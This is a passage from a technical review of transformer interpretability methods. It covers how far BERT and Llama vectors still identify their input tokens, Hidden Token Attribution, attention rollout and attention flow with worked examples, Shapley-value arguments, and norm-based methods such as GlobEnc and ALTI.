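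Without a map, a position's vector stayed close to its own input embedding up to layer 4, and the share of tokens identified then fell steadily. A linear map did much better, identifying 93 percent of tokens in the last layer. Comparing vectors by angle worked better than by distance, so the team conjectured that BERT encodes a token's identity mainly in the direction of its vector. The encoding also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in layers 11 and 12, but a map trained on layer 12 worked well on earlier layers.

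The 93 percent is less impressive than it sounds because the test has few wrong answers to choose from. An example contains 58 tokens on average, so random guessing would succeed 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.003 percent over BERT's whole vocabulary. More importantly, the candidates are mostly very different words. A vector that no longer distinguishes "was" from "were" still passes if only one of them occurs in the example.

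Position also makes the test easier. An input embedding is the sum of a token vector, a position vector and a segment vector, so each candidate in an example contains a different position vector. A map that recovered the position perfectly and nothing about the word would identify every token. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, which makes this extreme case unlikely. But even a rough position could narrow 58 candidates to a handful, and partial information about the word might then be enough to identify the token. Matching against word vectors alone, over the full vocabulary, would remove both advantages.

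### Keeping a word or predicting it again

A harder test gives weaker evidence that positions in the middle layers still stand for their words. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same text for three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in blanks as BERT does, and translating. They collected 1,000 occurrences of a word and 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose input vectors were most similar to its own. For each occurrence, they checked how many of its nearest neighbours in a given layer were the same word.

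In the next-word model, word identity faded steadily from layer to layer. The translation encoder kept most of it. In the fill-in-the-blank model, identity faded at first and then returned in the top two layers. A separate estimate of the mutual information between a vector and its input token showed the same three patterns. It was based on sorting millions of vectors into 10,000 clusters.

A single position can regain information it has lost about its word, because other positions still hold clues to the word and attention can bring them back. A layer as a whole cannot regain lost information, since everything in it comes from the layer below. Positions regain information because the fill-in-the-blank training task replaces some input words with random ones, so the model has to judge every word against its context. At the positions with random substitutes, Voita and colleagues found that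 information about the input word fell with depth while information about the correct word rose.

The high recovery rate at BERT's last layer may arise partly because BERT has predicted the input word again, since in ordinary text that word is usually also the one the context suggests. When the input word and the predicted word differ, the vector moves towards the predicted word and no longer stands for the word on the heatmap label. Brunner and colleagues saw no comparable recovery at the top of BERT, where identification declined with depth. Their trained map may explain the difference, because it can pick out identity information in the middle layers that has little effect on which vectors lie close together.

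Current decoders predict the next word, so there is less reason to expect their vectors to return to the input word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b with linear classifiers that chose from the model's entire vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b). Some classifiers predicted the token at the vector's own position, and others predicted a token up to three places earlier or one place later. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose.

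On the last token of a name or a long word, accuracy for the current and earlier tokens collapsed within the early layers. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a meaning related to the word. The team suggests that early layers replace such fragments with a representation of the whole word, and that "Star" and "Wars" merge into the film title in the same way. The effect was much weaker on the first and middle tokens of names, so general unfamiliarity with name tokens doesn't explain it. The experiments covered only English text and two models from one family.

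If Feucht and colleagues are right, a line to "Wars" in a middle layer of Llama is really a line to *Star Wars*. This labelling error would be fairly harmless if an analyst knew which tokens to group. The team built a score that uses the drop in classifier accuracy to find such groups, but with Llama-2 it recovered only about 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in a set of Wikipedia articles. With Llama-3, only 5 percent of the sequences it found in those articles were multi-token words or names.

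### How much of the vector depends on the word

To measure the word's share of a vector, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which uses derivatives. For the vector e_j at position j in some layer, they computed its derivative with respect to each input embedding x_i. This derivative is a table of 768 × 768 numbers that describes how every component of e_j responds to a small change in every component of x_i. The share of input token i is the norm of its table divided by the sum of the norms for all tokens:

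share of i in e_j = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The median share that a token contributed to the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after layer 1, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. The last figure is still about six times what it would be if all tokens contributed equally. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed more than any other single token. Some other token contributed more at 18 percent of positions by layer 6, and at 30 percent in the last two layers.

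The linear map failed on only 7 percent of tokens in the last layer, so it must have correctly identified at least 23 percent of tokens even though another token had a larger share at their positions.

The averages also hide differences between words. By the last layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept a larger share of their original input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did, so word labels are less reliable for function words. Most of the outside contribution came from nearby tokens, although distant tokens contributed more in later layers. In one example, the position of "he" drew mostly on "said". If the context comes from the same phrase, an attention line may point to the wrong word but still to the right part of the sentence. The [CLS] position is an exception, since it drew most heavily on the tokens around the first [SEP], where the two sentences meet.

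### Why gradients and norms disagree

These shares seem hard to square with the average mixing ratio of 18.8 percent that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT-base, which leaves 81.2 percent for the position itself. If such shares simply multiply from layer to layer, the two estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate of the word's own share | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
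| Hidden Token Attribution (median) | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| 81.2% retained per layer | 81% | 29% | 8% |

The two estimates nearly agree at the end, probably by coincidence. After layer 1, the gradient share shrinks by about 9 percent per layer on average, while the compounded share shrinks by 19 percent. The curves have different shapes and cross between layers 9 and 11, so their similar endpoints don't confirm either estimate.

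Much of the gap at layer 1 may come from how the methods add up context. The mixing ratio sums the vectors from other positions before taking the norm, so they can partly cancel. Hidden Token Attribution adds a separate norm for each token, so nothing cancels. If an example has 58 tokens and the other 57 contribute equally long vectors at right angles to one another, adding their lengths separately lowers a token's own share from 81 percent to 36 percent. Real contributions are neither equal nor at right angles, but the calculation shows that the same vector can yield both numbers.

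The methods also measure different things. A derivative does not account for the length of the contributing vector. Suppose an output equals 2a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 10. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so a gets a gradient share of 67 percent, although it contributes only 0.2 of the total of 10.2. Derivatives also describe only the effects of small changes, not of larger ones such as replacing "cat" with "dog".

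The mixing ratio leaves out the feed-forward network and treats the attention weights as fixed. But a position's own vector determines its query, so changing the word at that position changes which other positions it attends to. Hidden Token Attribution includes this effect and credits it to the position's own word, while the norm-based method counts everything drawn from other positions as context.

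Multiplying the shares across layers adds errors of its own. Neighbouring positions pick up part of a word's content in one layer and can send it back in the next, which the calculation leaves out. It also ignores the directions of the vectors, so it doesn't account for ways a later layer could cancel or reinforce old content. The 8 percent is therefore a rough guide to scale and can't support claims about a particular word or head.

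### What a deep head draws on

Readers of an attention map need to know how far the weights in a deep head differ from that head's dependence on the original words. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to the output of each head in BERT-base, using 1,800 sentence pairs. They limited inputs to 64 tokens so that non-unique attention weights would not distort the comparison.

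They first computed derivatives with respect to the vectors entering the head, and the shares they obtained correlated with the attention weights at more than 0.85 in 90 percent of heads. They took this as validating the method, but the formula makes close agreement almost inevitable. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to x_j is α_ij times the value matrix, which is the same for every token, so the shares would equal the attention weights exactly. The shares can differ from the weights only because changing a vector also changes the weights. The high correlation therefore doesn't count against weighted norms, which include the vector lengths that these derivatives leave out.

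After four layers, the correlation between attention weights and the shares of the original input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25. A deep attention map is thus a poor guide to which input words the head's output is sensitive to, even when it accurately describes how the head weights the positions it attends to.

Pascual and colleagues found that heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier positions, and heads in its later layers mostly to later ones. Measured by input shares, however, the later heads draw fairly evenly on the words before and after a position, because the later positions already contain a lot of earlier context. An analyst who looked only at the attention maps might wrongly conclude that these heads mostly gather information about the words that follow.

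The same measurements led the team to challenge the view that attention to [SEP] does nothing. Heads with vertical stripes on [SEP] were sensitive to words throughout the input, and the team concluded that BERT stores general context at [SEP] and retrieves it from there. The evidence for this is weak, because the derivative doesn't reflect the length of the vector. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1, the weighted norm is only 0.09, but [SEP], along with whatever words its vector responds to, still gets roughly 90 percent of the gradient share. Showing that the head retrieves useful context would require changing the vector at [SEP] and observing the effect on later layers.

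### Why invertibility does not restore the word-to-word reading

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder with randomly initialized parameters is, with probability 1, injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at their last positions. The result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

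The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model is composed of smooth (real-analytic) operations, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters so thin that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. Some parameters do separate the prompts, for example those that make a head attend to the first token where the prompts differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. The final step shows that gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of parameters on the thin set.

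The team also searched for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two produced the same vector at the last position in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after layer 1 and 0.62 apart in the final layer. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructed prompts exactly from the vectors of a single layer. It works from left to right, appending candidate tokens to the part it has recovered until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

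This is consistent with normalization and other components discarding information. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), a transformer can be invertible for the limited set of inputs that are actual text, even though it is not invertible for arbitrary input vectors.

Injectivity can't justify labelling a position with its own word. The last position's vector identifies the whole prompt, so if a position stood for every word that could be recovered from its vector, the last position would stand for every word in the prompt equally. BERT shows a mild form of this problem, since Brunner and colleagues could partly recover neighbouring tokens from a position's vector, though much less reliably than the position's own token.

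The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the vectors of two prompts are. It counts them as distinct even if the difference is too small for any later component to respond to. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions and recomputes the model's response to each candidate, so its success doesn't mean that the word is easy to read from the vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. Their proof covers only decoders, so it doesn't apply to BERT, the source of most of the disputed attention maps.

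The theorem does require a more careful description of token erasure. Feucht and colleagues' evidence that Llama forgets "Star" at the position of "Wars" is that a linear classifier can no longer find it there. The information may still be present in a form the classifier misses. But the linear test is more relevant for reading attention maps, because a head reads each position through its query, key and value matrices, which are also linear, and can't search through candidate prompts as SIPIT does. If no linear map can extract "Star" from the vector, a head in that layer is unlikely to retrieve it, even though an outside algorithm could reconstruct the entire prompt.

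## Attention rollout and attention flow

When a position in a deep layer mixes information from several words, an analyst can try to trace its attention back through the lower layers to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention maps, which makes them easy to apply to any transformer but also causes most of their failures.

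### Two calculations on one graph

Both methods treat the network as a graph with one node for each position in each layer and the input tokens at the bottom. An edge runs from every position to every position in the layer below, and its weight is the attention weight, averaged over the layer's heads. To represent the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema average each layer's map A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

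Ā = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Each row of Ā still sums to 1, and at least half of it stays at the position's own node.

In rollout, each weight is the share of content that passes along an edge. A path's share is the product of its weights, and a token's score is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Matrix multiplication computes these sums for every position at once:

rollout = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā_1

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. An input token's score is the maximum flow that can run from a position in a deep layer to that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

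Suppose a network has two tokens and two layers:

| | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, position 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Layer 2, position 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Layer 2, position 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.95) |

Two paths lead from position 1 at the top to token 1 in the input. One goes through position 1 in the middle, with weights 0.75 and 0.6, and the other goes through position 2, with weights 0.25 and 0.3. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives token 1 a score of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525 and token 2 a score of 0.475. Flow adds the smaller weight from each path, so token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

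The flow scores add up to 1.5 because the algorithm computes each token's score separately, starting with empty pipes. A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score, since content divided in rollout's proportions never exceeds a pipe's capacity. Rollout measures how much of a token would reach the position if content divided according to the weights, while flow measures the most that could reach it.

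The residual connection's weight of one half is an assumption, and it can change which token ranks first. Without any residual, rollout gives (0.4, 0.6), so token 2 leads. With a residual weight of one half, token 1 leads slightly. With a weight of 0.8, rollout gives (0.768, 0.232). Kobayashi and colleagues measured an average mixing ratio below 20 percent in BERT, which suggests that 0.8 is closer to the true weight for that model.

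The residual weight also determines how often content passes through attention as it moves up the layers. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* groups these terms by their number of attention steps. In a 12-layer model with a residual weight of 0.5, the weighted average is six steps, and paths with two or fewer account for 2 percent of the total weight. With a residual weight of 0.8, the average is 2.4 steps, and those short paths account for 56 percent.

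Abnar and Zuidema analyse a single head by multiplying its attention map by the rollout of the layers below it, with the heads in those layers combined. Chaining one head per layer would be wrong, because all the heads in the layers below contribute to the vectors each head receives.

### The agreement experiment

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given the sentence up to the verb. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". It was right 96 percent of the time. To find out which tokens it needed, they replaced each one in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared this ranking with the attention scores of the [CLS] position, which the classifier uses. The average rank correlations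 over 2,000 test sentences were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, both methods agree with the replacement test far better than the raw map does. They also agree better with input gradients, but the gaps are smaller: 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The deep raw maps were almost uniform in the plotted examples, so their rankings may depend on tiny differences between weights.

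However, the raw map of layer 1 already scores 0.69, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer rollout to that map. It does support the claims that a raw map from a deep layer is a poor guide to the tokens this model relies on, and that tracing attention back to the input corrects much of this problem.

At layer 1, rollout is just the raw attention map averaged with the identity matrix. In the [CLS] row, this averaging raises the share of [CLS] itself and leaves the order of all other tokens unchanged, so the drop in score from 0.69 to 0.32 must come entirely from ranking [CLS] too high. The share that never leaves the [CLS] position halves with every layer and is under 2 percent by layer 6, so part of rollout's improvement with depth may come from this error shrinking.

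The results were much weaker on a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the scores with input gradients on 100 sentences. No method exceeded 0.14 in any layer they reported. In the top layer, raw attention scored 0.09, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14, but results varied so much between sentences that these differences could be due to chance. The agreement task may suit the methods especially well because one noun usually determines the answer, whereas the evidence in a review is spread over many words.

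Abnar and Zuidema also tested BERT on two sentences with a masked pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow matched the model's preference between "his" and "her". In the other sentence, both flow and rollout matched it. These examples illustrate the methods, but two sentences are too few to show which is better.

### What averaged weights leave out

Rollout would be exact, up to scale, if heads copied vectors unchanged and the network had no feed-forward networks or normalization. Real heads apply value and output matrices, which can shrink a vector to almost zero. Suppose that in layer 2 of the worked example the transformed vector at position 2 is zero. Position 1 then receives nothing from position 2, but rollout still attributes a quarter of position 1's content to position 2. A head that puts spare weight on [SEP] causes the same error.

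Abnar and Zuidema suggested building the graph from effective attention instead. But effective attention weights can be negative, which makes them invalid as edge capacities in attention flow.

Averaging over heads can hide the one head that matters. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) applied flow to a RoBERTa model trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. The model rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 89 percent. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 10 percent and made "positive" the most likely class, at 59 percent. Flow still ranked "killer" as the most important ordinary token and gave the emoji a low score. Some heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but one head out of twelve putting all its weight on a token raises the average by only 8 percentage points.

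The emoji case also shows why an importance score needs a sign and a target class. The emoji favours "positive" and "killer" presumably favours "negative", but rollout and flow can't distinguish support from opposition because attention weights are never negative. Neither calculation uses the classifier's output, so each method's map is the same whether an analyst asks why the model chose "positive" or why it didn't choose "negative".

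The averages can still be informative. Metzger and colleagues trained a model to find truth values that make a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. Flow assigned much lower values to the bracketed variables than to b, whether the brackets came second or first. Because the correct answer is known, this is a cleaner test than most, but it covers only two formulas.

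### What repeated multiplication does to the map

Rollout has a further problem in deep networks, because repeated multiplication makes the scores for every position nearly the same. In the worked example, position 1 has the scores (0.525, 0.475) and position 2 has (0.315, 0.685). If the same two layers are repeated once, the scores become (0.425, 0.575) and (0.381, 0.619), and the highest-scoring token for position 1 changes from token 1 to token 2. Further repetitions bring both rows close to (0.40, 0.60).

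In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed this convergence with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in a map's two most different rows. The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows share no token with nonzero weight. For the averaged maps in the example, it is 0.3 in layer 1 and 0.7 in layer 2, and for their product it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With more than two tokens, the coefficient of a product can be smaller than the product of the coefficients, but never larger.

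They trained transformers of different depths to predict people's ages from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. The coefficient of the average rollout map fell steeply:

| Layers | Measured coefficient | If all rows of each attention map were identical |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The last column is 0.5 raised to the number of layers. If every position in a layer had the same attention weights, the rows of the rollout map would differ only because of the identity matrix, whose weight halves with each layer. The measured values are close to those in the last column, so the assumed residual weight largely determines how quickly the rows converge. With a residual weight of 0.8, the last column's value for 20 layers would be 0.012, about 12,000 times larger.

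The collapse does not show that the network itself has stopped distinguishing between positions. Biccari and colleagues' models all explained about 69 percent of the variance in age, regardless of depth. The components that rollout omits can also keep the positions' vectors distinct.

The theory also doesn't guarantee a collapse in every model. The rows could remain different if the attention maps approached the identity matrix in deeper layers. If the rows do converge, the row they share need not be uniform. In the trained models, the absolute differences between this shared row and an even spread added up to between 0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.018 before training. Training therefore shapes the shared row, but Biccari and colleagues don't claim that the row identifies the measurements that matter for the prediction. They compared the row with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each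 input contributes to a prediction. On average, the two methods shared between 50 and 78 percent of their top six measurements, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. Over all 72 measurements, the rank correlation was close to zero.

### Early tokens and sinks in decoders

Causal masking adds a strong bias towards the start of the text. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Take three tokens, and let every position spread its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. Rollout then gives the last position these scores:

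| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In every layer, the last position attends equally to all three tokens, but its attention combined over twelve layers goes almost entirely to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions that each position can attend to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses attention over many layers as a graph and also finds that the causal mask favours early tokens more as depth increases. Many decoders also encode relative positions in a way that weakens attention to distant tokens. This counteracts the mask's effect, so the combined bias need not rise or fall steadily with position.

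In real decoders, the first token is often also an attention sink, which speeds up the concentration. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* plots rollout for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.2-3B and finds nearly the same map for different texts, with almost all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as Llama's start-of-text marker. The sinks are weakest in the part of rollout with a single attention step and stronger in the part with two.

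The same work tests how much information about the individual text remains in rollout maps. It trains an image classifier on maps from several models to recognize which text produced a map, then tests it on maps from a model not used in training. For Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text from the complete rollout map 27.9 percent of the time. Using only the part of the map from paths with one, two or three attention steps, it was correct 52.6, 67.1 and 76.5 percent of the time, respectively. Rollout therefore contains distinctive information about the text, but the many paths with more steps obscure it. Accuracy rose from one to three steps, so fewer steps are not always better.

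Attention flow has a similar bias. Suppose that every edge in the attention graph of a decoder with several layers has the same capacity c, and that the tenth position makes the prediction. Content from the first token can flow through all ten positions, so its maximum flow is 10c. Content from the tenth token can flow only through its own position, so its maximum is c. Metzger and colleagues, who extended flow to decoders, describe the bias as favouring later tokens and divide the flow by a number meant to remove it. As printed, however, their divisor simplifies to the same number for every input token, so it can't change the ranking.

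They found that the first token dominated in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a conversation model, whatever the text. They suggest that heavy attention to the first token might be useful in DialogPT because many of the Reddit conversations it was trained on consist of very short sentences. The counting argument is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. Changes in the scores between predictions may be more informative than the scores themselves. For example, when GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the flow to "profession" rose sharply as the model predicted "doctor".

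Researchers still use rollout with current decoders, but in modified form. Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, use it to locate objects in videos with models that process both images and text. Plain rollout was too noisy because averaging all heads let irrelevant regions and visual sinks dominate. They give more weight to heads that attend strongly to some part of the image. They also run the model twice, once with a question about the object and once with a request to describe the background, and subtract the second map from the first. This largely cancels sinks that appear regardless of the instruction. The resulting map is useful for locating an object, but because of the subtraction, its values are no longer shares of a position's content.

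### Flow and the Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical argument for flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. They treat the tokens of one layer as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the total flow. A player's Shapley value is the amount that player adds to the payoff, averaged over all orders in which the players could join. Shapley values are the only division of the payoff that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, players who never change the payoff receive nothing, and players who always change it equally receive equal amounts.

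In their proof, they compute the maximum flow once, for the whole graph. They argue that blocking one token removes exactly its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Each token then adds the same amount whichever tokens joined before it, and that amount is its Shapley value.

Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the graph. In the worked example, token 1 alone can receive 0.85 from position 1, and token 2 alone can receive 0.65. Together they can receive only 1, the combined capacity of the pipes leaving position 1. If one recomputes the flow for each group of players, token 1 adds 0.85 when it joins first and 0.35 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.6, and token 2's is 0.4. These values differ from both the flow and rollout scores.

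Computing the flow only once avoids this problem, but the maximum flow may not be unique. Token 1 can receive any amount from 0.35 to 0.85 of the total flow of 1, and token 2 receives the rest. Every such split is a maximum flow, so a token's share depends on which one the algorithm finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, conclude that the scores in the 2021 proof are not well defined and report that such ties are common in practice.

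Their remedy is to add a small penalty that grows without limit as a pipe gets close to empty or full, which gives the problem exactly one solution. In the example, a very small penalty gives a division of about (0.56, 0.44). Rollout's division of (0.525, 0.475) is also a maximum flow, so by the reasoning of the 2021 proof its scores would be Shapley values too, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that rollout scores cannot be.

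Later proofs avoid the competition between tokens by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate flow for each token, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use their unique solution. Metzger and colleagues call their own result trivial. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, so raw attention weights would qualify too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that attention weights can't be Shapley values assumes a different game, in which removing a token redistributes its weight to the others.

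More importantly, none of these games involves the model's prediction. The fairness conditions guarantee a score of zero for a token that carries no flow, but not for a token that has no effect on the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects the model's confidence. It can't when the flow starts from a single position such as [CLS], because every row of weights sums to 1 and the total is therefore 1 for every input.

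### Masking tests and cost

Since the theory doesn't connect flow to predictions, its usefulness has to be tested. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ranked the tokens of each text by several methods, masked the top 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90 percent, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method found tokens the model needed more. The datasets were four collections of reviews and one of news articles:

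| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow with gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. It also did worse on the same four when the researchers masked the lowest-ranked tokens instead, where a good method should cause only a small drop. These results are strong evidence that tracing attention back to the input doesn't always improve a ranking. Flow did better than raw attention on four datasets but worse than integrated gradients, applied here to the input tokens, on all five. The flow in this test differs slightly from Abnar and Zuidema's because Azarkhalili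 and Libbrecht define the capacities without the identity matrix.

The method in the last row defines each pipe's capacity differently. It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads. This connects the graph to a particular prediction, and on IMDB it raised the score from 0.313 to 0.498. It was the best of all the methods tested on four datasets, but two others did slightly better on Yelp. Setting negative products to zero still discards evidence against the predicted class.

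Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and a text of n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of d·n² operations and flow on the order of d²·n⁴, so doubling the length of the text would multiply the first by 4 and the second by 16. Computing flow for GPT-2's short sentence about John's profession took Metzger and colleagues between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds on a personal computer. Faster algorithms exist, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found their running times comparable to those of other explanation methods, but they still name long inputs as the main limitation, since flow problems generally can't be solved in parallel. To save time, Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or averaging layers, or merging the pieces of a word into one node. Skipping and averaging rely on heads keeping the same role from one layer to the next, which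 an analyst would have to check for each model.

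## Tracing measured contributions through the layers and testing the result

Attention rollout multiplies raw attention weights, but the same calculation works on any set of maps that show how much each position takes from every other. An analyst can therefore multiply maps of measured contributions instead. Methods that do this agree much better with other evidence than rollout does, although the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

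### Multiplying corrected maps

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the decomposition of the attention block into one term per position to include the second layer normalization. It measures the length of each term to build a map for each layer, then multiplies the maps as in rollout. Averaging with the identity matrix is unnecessary because a position's own term already contains the residual connection. *GlobEnc* leaves out the feed-forward network because it is nonlinear, but keeps its effect on the standard deviation in the second normalization.

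They trained BERT-base to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), to decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts another (MNLI), and to detect hate speech (HateXplain). For each text, they compared the [CLS] position's scores with gradient × input, which multiplies each component of an input vector by the derivative of the class score and takes the length of the result. The average rank correlations were:

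| Maps multiplied | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, residual assumed to be half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, residual assumed to be half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

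Vector lengths and the measured residual account for nearly all of the improvement. Lengths matter more on SST-2 and MNLI, while on HateXplain the measured residual alone helps slightly more than lengths do. The two normalizations together add only 0.03 to 0.06.

Adding the first normalization alone makes the map much worse, and adding the second as well restores it. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalizations have extreme learned scales in a few components, which tend to work in opposite directions. They suggest that these extremes partly cancel when both normalizations are included. The same pattern appeared in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, which is trained on a different task.

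On SST-2, tracing through the layers also raised the correlation with gradient × input, from 0.41 for the corrected map of the top layer alone to 0.77 for the product of all twelve corrected maps.

This test can't show that GlobEnc is better than gradient × input, because it uses gradient × input as the correct answer. Gradient × input scores also need only one backward pass through the network. GlobEnc is more useful for mapping contributions between every pair of positions. Computing comparable maps with a modified form of Hidden Token Attribution took about two hours for 256 reviews, while all the weight-based and norm-based maps together took five seconds.

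### Measuring distance from the output

ALTI replaces length with closeness to the output. Let y be the attention block's output at a position, and t_j the term that position j contributes to it. Ferrando and colleagues define j's share as

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t_j‖₁) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t_k‖₁)

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's components, known as the L1 norm. They then multiply the layers' maps of shares, again without an identity matrix.

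One reason for using this formula is that it accounts for a term's direction as well as its length. Suppose three terms, (3, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), add up to an output of (2, 2). Measured by Euclidean length, their shares are 48, 30 and 22 percent, even though the third term points directly away from the output. The output's L1 norm is 4, and the terms' L1 distances from it are 2, 2 and 6, so ALTI gives them shares of 50, 50 and 0 percent.

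The other reason is that a few components of BERT's vectors are very large, and computing an ordinary (L2) length squares them. In a vector with 767 components of 0.1 and one of 5, the large component makes up 77 percent of the squared length but only 6 percent of the L1 norm.

Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence that a token worked against the output. The formula can also fail when long terms nearly cancel. For example, the terms (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0) add up to the output (0.1, 0), but both scores are zero, so the shares are undefined. The residual connection makes such extreme cancellation unlikely in practice, but a term that overshoots the output still loses credit.

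Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the tokens that a method ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_(k in B) [ p(text) − p(text without its top k%) ]

Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain:

sufficiency = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_(k in B) [ p(text) − p(top k% alone) ]

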